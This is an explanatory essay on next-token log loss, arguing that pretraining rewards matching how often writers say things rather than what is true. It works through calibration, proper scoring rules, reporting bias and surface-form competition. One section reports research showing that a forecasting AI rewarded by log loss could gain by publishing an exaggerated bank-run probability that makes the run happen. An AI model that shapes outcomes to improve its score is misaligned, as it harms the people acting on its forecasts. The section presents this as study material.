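# Does Next-Token Log Loss Reward Tracking the World or Tracking What Writers Say?

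## What a language model is trained to predict and how its confidence is judged

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and score its probabilities against the words the writers used. These probabilities may be forecasts of what people write rather than claims about the world, even though much of the writing is about the world.

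When Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. Many people believe this, but *TruthfulQA*, the Lin, Hilton and Evans paper, counts it as false. Suppose a model gives "arthritis" a probability of 60 percent as the continuation of "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop". If six in ten of the people who write those words go on to write "arthritis", then 60 percent is exactly right as a forecast of text, even though it is badly wrong as a judgement about joints.

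Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" when it has high likelihood on the text that the model learned from. They contrast this with a failure to learn, as when GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123 and answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Hardly anyone writes 14,812 after that question, so the answer is also a poor prediction of text.

The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. In the experiments in *Popular but Wrong* (2025), roughly 40 to 70 percent of the wrong answers named a person or thing more popular than the correct one, such as a better-known director instead of a film's real one. Pages about the film presumably mostly name its real director, so the famous name would be a poor prediction of those pages as well as a factual error, even though it looks like imitation.

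### Tokens, pretraining and log loss

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens so far form the context, and the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Its example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a longer phrase. After "all", the example model gives 0.77 to "the", so the phrase "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

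The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect a fixed body of text, and at each position in each document the model receives the real preceding tokens and outputs its probabilities for the next one. Nobody has to label anything, because the document itself supplies the answer. The score is the next-token log loss, also called cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the document continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53. A model that had put 0.99 on the right token would lose only 0.01, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Over a stretch of T tokens the loss is the average

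$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t),$$

where $w_1, \ldots, w_t$ is the context and $w_{t+1}$ is the token that the document has next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, step by step, to bring this average down. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects its best score by reporting the probabilities it really holds, and by no other report.

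The scored event is which token comes next in the document. The formula does not include whether the text is true, so each token counts the same on a page that repeats the arthritis story as on a page that refutes it.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, most of the text used to train language models comes from the web, and developers add more carefully curated material. C4, a well-known web collection, holds 156 billion tokens of English and seems to consist largely of patents, Wikipedia and news sites. Dolma, a later collection, has three trillion tokens and adds academic papers, code, books and social media. Developers also remove duplicates and run filters that often favour pages resembling Wikipedia or books. These choices shape the text distribution, which is how often each continuation follows a given context in the text from which training data come. Its frequencies therefore need not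 match how many people believe something or how often it happens.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions if the context looks like an exam paper.

AI assistants have gone through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. The model is still scored by log loss, but now on these chosen responses. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a second model that scores responses, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Developers also use reinforcement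 learning to improve step-by-step reasoning and tool use.

Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a reward is given to a single response, not to a distribution over responses. A model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the best response, whereas it does best under log loss by spreading its probability as the text does. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which preserves some of the spread. Even so, an assistant's token probabilities and those of its base model come from different training problems.

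### Calibration

The standard test of probability forecasts comes from meteorologists, who were checking probabilities against outcomes long before language models existed. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events given a probability of 30 percent happen in the long run. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from programmes in the United States that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

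Consider a made-up forecaster who issues twenty forecasts of rain, using only four different numbers.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Gap (points) | Gap × share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 20 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 10 | 2.5 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the forecast. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points for 40 and 70 percent lie below the diagonal because it rained less often than forecast, and the points for 10 and 90 percent lie above it.

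Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the forecasts:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{frequency}_m - \text{average forecast}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of forecasts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the number in all. The last column of the table adds up to 12.5 points, so the ECE is 0.125. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.

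Small samples can produce gaps by luck. If the true chance of rain is 40 percent, five independent days will bring at most one rainy day about a third of the time. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose we use only two, below and above 50 percent. In the lower bin the average forecast is 25 percent and it rained on 20 percent of the days. In the upper bin both figures are 80 percent. The ECE falls to 0.025, a fifth of what it was, for the same forecasts and the same weather. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of real rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got drastically different diagrams. They propose an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically.

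A deeper limitation is that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. It rained on ten of the twenty days in the table, so a second forecaster who said "50 percent" every morning would have an ECE of exactly zero. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recall a theorem that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather, without using any meteorology.

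The constant forecaster cannot separate wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart make this precise with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower is better. The score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. For the forecaster in the table, the parts are 0.0175 and 0.14, for a total of 0.1575. For the constant forecaster, they are 0 and 0.25. Log loss ranks the two in the same order, at 0.48 against 0.69. The forecaster in the table does better on both scores despite its worse calibration because its forecasts carry more information.

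Actual forecasts show the same trade-off. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked about 1.4 million rain forecasts by the US National Weather Service. Rain or snow fell in about 22 percent of the periods, so a constant forecast of 22 percent would have been calibrated overall. Most of the probabilities the Service used in the warm season failed a strict test of calibration, but its day-ahead forecasts for that season had a squared error 36 percent lower than that of the constant forecast.

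For a language model, the forecast is usually its confidence in an answer, and the event is that the answer is correct. When there are several possible answers, evaluators often keep only the most probable one. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) works through this method by hand on nine samples that a program classifies as cats, dogs or toads. One sample is a dog, but the program gives "toad" 92 percent, so the sample counts as a miss in the highest-confidence bin. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts this kind of calibration in models trained with log loss, but finds no reason to expect it after RLHF.

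Developers now seldom publish calibration measurements. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found none in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them.

### Three things a probability might describe

Any calibration result depends on which event the probability refers to. For a language model, the event could be that a certain word comes next, that a certain claim is true, or that the model's own answer is right.

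Pretraining scores the probability a model gives to the next word. The probability of a claim is harder to calculate, even where truth is not at issue, because one claim can be worded in many ways. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that reads a patient's record and gives 0.45 to the phrase "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, so the urgent meaning has a probability of 0.60. Rewording the prompt without adding information might change the two figures to 0.20 and 0.40, which would change the most probable phrase but leave the urgent meaning at 0.60. That figure is still a probability over language. In the example, calibration on separate cases converts it into a probability of 0.51 that the patient's condition is in fact urgent.

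That last figure is a world probability, meaning the probability that something is or will be the case, whatever anyone writes about it. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, test models on such probabilities. They describe a respondent to a US census survey, with details such as age and sex, and ask whether the person's income was (A) below $50,000 or (B) above it. People who fit the same description have different incomes, so even the best possible forecast is often far from certain. In the main version of the test, the researchers use the model's token probabilities for the letters "A" and "B", which are word probabilities, as its forecast of the world probability.

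A model's token probability for an outcome can differ from the world probability even when the model estimates the world perfectly. Wagner and Abend show this with a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. A model that must guess the outcome does best to answer "heads" every time, which makes it right 70 percent of the time. If it answered "heads" only 70 percent of the time, it would be right 58 percent of the time. The best guesser therefore gives the word "heads" a probability of 1, although the coin's probability of landing heads is 0.7. A base model that continues a story about the coin may give a third number, which depends on how often writers choose heads. Wagner and Abend conclude that someone who wants the world probability should generally use a stated probability, which the model writes out, as in "70 percent", rather than a token probability.

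The chance that the model's own answer is right depends on the answer as well as on the world. For the same coin it is 70 percent after the answer "heads" and 30 percent after "tails". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two ways to obtain this number. In one, a follow-up message asks the model for the probability, between 0 and 1, that its guess is correct. In the other, the prompt contains the proposed answer and asks whether it is correct, "True" or "False", and the confidence is

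$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

If a model assigns probability 0.54 to "True" and 0.36 to "False", its normalized confidence in "True" is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are markedly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as a user's, although the source doesn't affect whether the answer is true.

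The True-or-False method still measures the probability of a word. A base model trained on many pages that endorse the arthritis story could assign 60 percent to "True" for the same reason it assigned 60 percent to "arthritis".

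## Why log loss rewards matching the distribution of text

A short calculation shows why training would move a base model towards 60 percent for "arthritis" even if a better answer were within its reach. Suppose that 60 percent of the pages that ask what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot go on to answer "arthritis", which is wrong, and 40 percent answer "nothing", which is right. Treat each answer as a single token. A model that reports 60/40 loses −ln 0.6, or 0.511, on each page with the wrong answer and −ln 0.4, or 0.916, on each page with the right one. Its average loss is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or 0.673 nats. (The nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural.)

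A model that puts 90 percent on "nothing" and 10 percent on "arthritis" loses only 0.105 nats on the pages with the right answer, but 2.303 on the majority of pages, which have the wrong one. Its average loss is 1.424 nats, more than twice that of a model that matches the proportions in the pages. Log loss therefore penalises the model for putting high probability on the true answer when most pages give the false one.

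### Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the scored event, $p$ the forecaster's report, and $\ell(p,i)$ the loss when outcome $i$ occurs. The expected loss is

$$L(p,q) = \sum_i q_i\,\ell(p,i).$$

The rule is proper if $L(q,q) \le L(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so no report has a lower expected loss than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. Many authors flip the sign and maximise a reward instead, which is equivalent.

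The idea comes from work on human forecasters. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in *Rational Decisions* (1952) to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 worked out which scoring rules are proper for a finite number of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery proved a more general theorem in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (report 2005, journal article 2007).

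Their theorem ties every proper rule to a convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight-line function of the true probabilities. Under a proper rule, honest reporting earns the highest expected reward, so its graph is the upper edge of all these lines, which is always convex. If the edge is strictly convex, each line touches it at only one point, so each report is best for only one true distribution. There are infinitely many strictly convex functions, so there are infinitely many strictly proper rules, including log loss.

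### The proof for log loss

Under log loss, $\ell(p,i) = -\ln p_i$. Adding and subtracting the same quantity splits the expected loss into two parts:

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i}_{\text{entropy } H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\text{KL divergence } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

The entropy depends only on the true distribution, so the forecaster cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the report is from the true distribution. We still need to show that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$.

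For any positive number $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Put $x = p_i/q_i$ and sum over the outcomes that can occur, that is, those with $q_i > 0$:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i p_i - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

Equality holds only if $p_i = q_i$ for every outcome that can occur. These probabilities add up to 1, so the report must give every other outcome probability 0. The true distribution is therefore the only report that minimizes expected log loss.

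In the knuckle example the entropy is 0.673 nats. Even a perfect forecaster has that much loss on average, because the question does not determine which answer a given page will contain. The second model's loss of 1.424 is 0.673 plus a KL divergence of 0.751, which is the extra loss from putting 90 percent on the right answer.

The proof applies to any kind of outcome, so log loss rewards reporting the true probability of whichever event is scored. In pretraining, that event is the next token, so $q$ is the text distribution. If the scored event were whether a person who cracks their knuckles develops arthritis, the best report would be the real-world probability that they do.

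### From whole documents to single tokens

One could also treat a whole document as the outcome. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of the sequence into a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\ln p(x_1,\ldots,x_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}).$$

In the textbook example, the loss on the phrase "all the" is −ln 0.34, or about 1.08, which is the sum of the losses on its two words, 0.82 and 0.26. Scoring a document by log loss is therefore the same as adding up the log losses on its tokens.

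*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) averages this sum over documents. At each position, the expected loss depends on the gap between the model's distribution for the next token and the true one, given the tokens before it. Each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the text. The average is lowest only when the two distributions match after every context that occurs. Such a model also gives every whole document its true probability.

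Because the comparison is made separately for each context, the best prediction for the same question can differ from page to page. Suppose that three-quarters of the pages about knuckles are forum posts, of which 75 percent answer "arthritis", and the rest are medical pages, of which 15 percent do, so the overall share is still 60 percent. A model that predicts 60/40 everywhere still has an average loss of 0.673 nats. If it can identify the kind of page from the preceding text, its best prediction for "arthritis" is 75 percent on forums and 15 percent on medical pages, which lowers its average loss to 0.527 nats. It then assigns the right answer a probability of 85 percent on medical pages, but only because that is how often medical pages contain it.

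### Locality

Log loss uses only the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property local. The Brier score for many outcomes is not local, because it also depends on the squared probabilities of the outcomes that did not happen.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible sequences of twenty tokens. Computing a Brier score on whole sequences would require the squared probability of every one of them, whereas log loss requires only the probability of the sequence that appears in the text. Shao and colleagues give this as the main reason why only log loss became widely used for language generation.

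Bernardo proved in 1979, under some regularity conditions, that every proper local rule is the logarithm, up to a scale factor and a term that the forecast cannot affect. A simplified version of the argument assumes at least three outcomes and a rule that gives a score of $s(p_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs. If forecasting the true probabilities $q$ maximizes the expected score, then moving a tiny amount of forecast probability from outcome $j$ to outcome $i$ must leave the expected score unchanged to first order, so $q_i s'(q_i) = q_j s'(q_j)$. With a third outcome to absorb the difference, $q_i$ and $q_j$ can vary independently. The product $x\,s'(x)$ must then be the same constant $c$ for every $x$, which makes $s(x) = c\ln x$ plus a constant. The argument fails with only two outcomes because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other.

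A local rule gives no partial credit for near misses. If a page gives the year as 1987, the model gains no more from having put probability on 1986 than on 1492. Gneiting and Raftery note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules sensitive to distance, since 19 degrees is a better forecast than 5 when the temperature turns out to be 20.

Developers can now do without locality. Shao and colleagues apply non-local rules one token at a time, where the list of outcomes is only as long as the vocabulary. They trained translation and summarisation models with the Brier and spherical scores, both strictly proper, and used the same scores to fine-tune the openly available language models LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. In several cases the models generated better text than with log loss. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not use token probabilities.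 Its model predicts a list of numbers that encodes four tokens at once, and is trained with a strictly proper rule that needs only samples from the model. It performed about as well as strong conventional models with less computation.

All these rules are strictly proper, so a model gets the best expected score under each by reporting the text distribution. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize other reports. A model that puts 100 percent on "nothing" gets an infinite log loss the first time a page has "arthritis", while its expected Brier score is 0.60, against 0.24 for the 60/40 report. Replacing log loss with another strictly proper rule would reduce the penalty for putting all the probability on the true answer, but matching the text distribution would still score best.

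### What "incentive" means for a trained model

Gneiting and Raftery describe a forecaster who chooses what forecast to quote. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, she has no incentive to quote anything other than her best judgement. A language model in pretraining makes no such choice. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) applies the same logic to a fitted model by replacing the forecaster's belief with the distribution of the data. The model whose distribution matches that of the data then gets the best expected score, whether or not it has any beliefs to report.

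The model computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives how the loss changes with each logit. Under log loss, each example pushes the logit of the token that came next up by 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and pushes every other token's logit down by that token's probability.

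When the model gives "arthritis" 10 percent, the six pages in ten that use the word push its logit up by 0.9, and the other four push it down by 0.1. The average push is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.5 upwards. In general, the average push is 0.6 minus the model's current probability, so it disappears when that probability reaches 60 percent. In pretraining, "incentive" means only that training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and that the changes stop when the model's probabilities match the text. The model doesn't have to want a good score, or know the right answer and hold it back.

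### Rules that favour a single answer

Suppose a forecaster's score were simply the probability it gave to what happened. If "arthritis" is the answer 60 percent of the time and "nothing" the rest, a model that gives "arthritis" probability $p$ and "nothing" the remainder has an expected score of $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the model does best by putting 100 percent on the more common answer. The rule is therefore improper, and Gneiting and Raftery use it as an example of a score that is intuitively appealing but encourages overconfidence in the likeliest outcomes.

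| Report ("arthritis" / "nothing") | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected payment under the improper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.984 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.673 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 / 90 | 1.424 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0 / 100 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Lower is better in the two middle columns, and higher is better in the last. Reporting 90 percent on the right answer scores badly under all three rules, and the improper rule ends up further from the truth than log loss does.

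Accuracy, which measures how often the model's top answer is correct, is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. If "arthritis" comes up 60 percent of the time, any forecast that gives it more than half the probability scores 0.6 on average, whether that probability is 51 percent or 99 percent. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are right.

Li and colleagues tried the improper rule in supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, averaged 36.5 percent on five sets of mathematics problems after fine-tuning with the improper rule and 22.7 percent with log loss. Log loss did better on puzzles with words drawn out of keyboard characters, which are almost absent from pretraining data. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 percent of these puzzles after training with log loss and none after training with the improper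 rule.

The pushes on the logits explain much of the reversal. Under the improper rule, each push is the log loss push multiplied by the probability the model already gave the next token. Before fine-tuning, the mathematics model gave the tokens of the training solutions an average probability of 0.81, so most pushes stayed nearly as strong as under log loss. On the puzzles the average was around 0.01, so a typical push shrank to about a hundredth of its log loss strength. The improper rule therefore strengthens answers the model already favours and does little to add new ones. That helps in mathematics, where the favoured token is usually right. In the knuckle example, the average push on "arthritis" is $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which stays positive until the model is certain of the wrong answer.

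### Limits of the theorem

The proof identifies the best possible report but doesn't show how close a trained model comes to it. A model can have a low average loss and still make large errors in rare contexts. If the knuckle question comes up once in a million tokens, putting 90 percent on "nothing" raises the average loss per token by less than one millionth of a nat. A model could therefore keep the right answer there, or drift to some third answer, with almost no effect on its average loss. Small errors add little loss even in common contexts, since reporting 65/35 instead of 60/40 adds only about 0.005 nats each time.

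The model must also be able to express the true distribution. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) states this condition alongside the same split of log loss into entropy and KL divergence. A model too small to tell forum posts from medical pages can't assign 75 percent on forum posts and 15 percent on medical pages, so the best it can do is 60 percent on both. In a real network, the same parameters are used in millions of contexts, so a change that improves one prediction can worsen another.

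Finally, training uses a finite sample of text, whereas the proof takes the expectation over the whole distribution the text comes from. Gneiting and Raftery show that a model fitted with a strictly proper scoring rule converges to the true distribution as the sample grows, provided the model can represent it. A small sample can overstate or understate how common the right answer is. If only ten training pages included the knuckle question, there would be about one chance in six that six or more of them gave the right answer, and a model that fitted those pages exactly would then give the right answer the higher probability by luck.

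Most long contexts occur only once in any corpus. A model minimises its training loss on such a context by giving 100 percent probability to the token that followed, which amounts to memorising the page. To predict new pages well, the model has to apply regularities it learned from other contexts, and the theorem does not determine which ones.

### Forecasts that influence their outcome

In the proof, $q$ stays the same whatever $p$ the forecaster reports. McCarthy stated this condition in 1956 when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). Forecasts that do influence the event they predict are called performative.

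Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the number, so the number changes the risk. In their example, if the newspaper publishes a probability $p$, the chance of a run becomes

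$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Three forecasts (10, 60 and 90 percent) equal the risk after publication. Oesterheld and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty.

Minimising expected log loss does not lead to any of the three honest forecasts. The expected loss is now $H(f(p)) + \mathrm{KL}(f(p)\,\|\,p)$, so the forecaster can lower it by reducing the divergence or by making the outcome more predictable, which reduces the entropy. The expected loss is 0.325 nats for the honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent, and 0.673 for the honest forecast of 60 percent. The lowest expected loss, about 0.252, comes from publishing 97 percent, which makes the chance of a run about 94 percent. A forecaster that minimised its expected loss would therefore exaggerate the danger and help to bring down the bank, even though log loss is strictly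 proper.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only honest forecast does not get the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 percent. When there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is bounded, one can design a rule that makes the dishonesty arbitrarily small, but no rule can do this with three or more outcomes.

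Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half. In their simplified example, distancing always prevents the wave and the wave always comes without it, so publishing any forecast makes it wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by giving a separate probability of many cases for each policy, high without distancing and low with it. Even then, the usual proper scoring rules do not in general give the correct pair of forecasts the best expected score.

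Pretraining on a fixed corpus meets McCarthy's condition, because the probability a model gives to "arthritis" cannot change the word a writer chose years ago. Models do affect later corpora, because people publish model-generated text and developers collect it for the next round of training. Within each round, though, the text stays fixed while the model changes, so the model cannot lower its loss by making writers more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining of this kind leads to honest fixed points under suitable conditions. The danger arises when developers reward a deployed system for forecasts that people act on before the outcome is known, and train it in a way that lets it gain by changing that outcome.

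## When what writers say differs from what is so

Log loss rewards a model for learning how often each continuation appears in text. What writers choose to mention and what they get wrong determine how far those frequencies differ from how often the events described actually happen.

### From states of the world to text

Let $s$ be a possible state of the world, such as whether this morning's ferry sailed, and let $w$ be a text that someone might write about it. Writing nothing counts as one of the possible texts. The probability of $w$ is then a sum over all the states:

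$$P(w) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(w \mid s).$$

The first factor is the world probability. The second is the probability that someone writes $w$ when the world is in state $s$, which describes the reporting process.

Developers can train a model only on what people did write, so its best forecast is a share of the reports. Let $R(y \mid s)$ be the probability that someone reports outcome $y$ when the state is $s$, adding together all the wordings of $y$. The share of reports that give outcome $y$ is

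$$T(y) = \frac{\sum_s P(s)\,R(y \mid s)}{\sum_z \sum_s P(s)\,R(z \mid s)}.$$

If writers never report the wrong outcome, $R(y \mid s)$ is zero unless $s$ is $y$, and the formula shrinks to

$$T(y) = \frac{P(y)\,r(y)}{\sum_z P(z)\,r(z)},$$

where $r(y)$ is the rate at which people write up outcome $y$ when it happens. If that rate is the same for every outcome, it cancels. The world probabilities add up to 1, so $T(y) = P(y)$.

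The notation leaves out two further conditions. First, $T(y)$ covers every wording of an outcome, but a model assigns each wording its own probability, so someone has to add them up. Second, the prompt must pick out the population the reader has in mind. A prompt that reads like a winter storm report will yield probabilities for winter sailings, which are a poor guide to the whole year. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) gives a real example from Cyc, a long-running project to build a database of common sense. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its only entries from that period were about famous people.

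The probability of an event and the probability that writers report it can also match by coincidence. If writers misreport a fifth of a fair coin's heads as tails and a fifth of its tails as heads, they still report heads half the time.

### A worked example

Suppose storms cancel the morning ferry on 10 percent of days, and a local news site reports 90 percent of the cancellations but only 5 percent of the sailings. Over 1,000 days, 100 cancellations produce 90 reports and 900 sailings produce 45. Cancellations make up 67 percent of the reports, so the best forecast that a report will say "cancelled" is 67 percent, although the ferry is cancelled on only 10 percent of days. A model that gave "cancelled" 10 percent would have an average loss of 1.57 nats per report, against 0.64 for a model that gave it 67 percent.

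Anyone who knows the reporting rates can undo the distortion by working with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{cancelled})}{P(\text{sailed})} = \frac{T(\text{cancelled})}{T(\text{sailed})} \times \frac{r(\text{sailed})}{r(\text{cancelled})} = \frac{2}{1} \times \frac{0.05}{0.90} = \frac{1}{9}.$$

Odds of one to nine are a probability of 10 percent. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, but the answer is sensitive to it. Someone who guessed that the site mentions 10 percent of ordinary sailings instead of 5 would get 18 percent.

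A reader cannot work out the rates from the reports alone, because a port where storms cancel two sailings in three, with a site that reports every day, would produce the same mix of pages. Counting the days without a report would show that 9 percent of days bring a report of a cancellation and 4.5 percent a report of a sailing, but two numbers are not enough to work out three unknowns (the chance of a cancellation and the two reporting rates). The missing information has to come from another source, such as the port's own log.

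Mistakes also distort the frequencies. Suppose the ferry is cancelled on 10 percent of days, and the site reports every day but is wrong one time in five, whether the ferry sailed or not. The share of "cancelled" reports is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26 percent. If the error rate is known, the true rate can be recovered: (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10. As the error rate approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero. At one half, the site is equally likely to write "cancelled" whether or not the ferry sailed, so no number of reports would reveal how often it was cancelled.

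Some facts never vary, such as whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. For these, the share of pages that give the wrong answer measures only how often writers who address the question make the mistake.

### Several wordings for one outcome

Suppose 67 percent of reports about cancelled ferries say the ferry was cancelled, but use different verbs. Of all the reports, 30 percent use "cancelled", 25 percent "called off" and 12 percent "scrapped". The other 33 percent use "sailed". The most probable single wording is then "sailed", even though two-thirds of the reports say the ferry was cancelled. Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface-form competition in 2021.

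Adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer works in simple cases. But Wagner and Abend point out that it is unclear which event an answer like "probably heads" should count toward, and that a longer answer may describe several events at once.

Common words also have an advantage that has little to do with the event. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that models fall back on the overall frequency of each word in text when the context tells them little. They write a model's probability for a word as proportional to

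$$p_{\text{overall}}(w)^{\lambda} \times L_{\text{context}}(w),$$

where the second factor is the support that the context gives to the word, and the exponent $\lambda$ measures how heavily the model leans on overall frequency. If one word is 100 times as common as another, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 multiplies its odds by ten. In the Llama models they tested, $\lambda$ fell quickly as a coherent passage went on, and it was generally lower in larger models. When they shuffled the words of the passage for one small model, it stayed high.

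As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing the probability of each answer by its prior probability, meaning how likely its words are in the first place. This corrects for common words but doesn't supply the rate at which writers report each outcome.

### The case against reading token probabilities as event probabilities

Wagner and Abend argue that researchers should not treat token probabilities as probabilities of events. They describe a writer who has beliefs about an event and puts them into words to serve a goal, and they distinguish writers who have seen the outcome from those who have to guess it.

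Suppose a biased coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads. If every writer watches the toss and reports it accurately, 70 percent of the reports say heads, and a perfect text predictor gives the word "heads" a probability of 70 percent, matching the coin. The two probabilities can differ if writers lie, misperceive the toss or think the outcome too obvious to mention.

A writer who has not seen the toss can only predict it. For such predictions to match the coin, the writer must estimate its odds correctly and then say "heads" at random 70 percent of the time. But a writer who wants to be right as often as possible will always say "heads", so a model trained on such predictions with ordinary log loss should put nearly all its probability on that word, even if the writers know the coin's odds exactly. If half the text in some context came from eyewitnesses and half from these guessers,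 the best forecast of "heads" would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1, or 85 percent, which is neither the coin's probability nor anyone's belief about it.

The same gap appears between two similar prompts. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a probability roughly equal to how often writers use it there. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the best answer is always "are", so its probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend criticise earlier work that expected the two probabilities to match and treated the difference as a flaw in the model.

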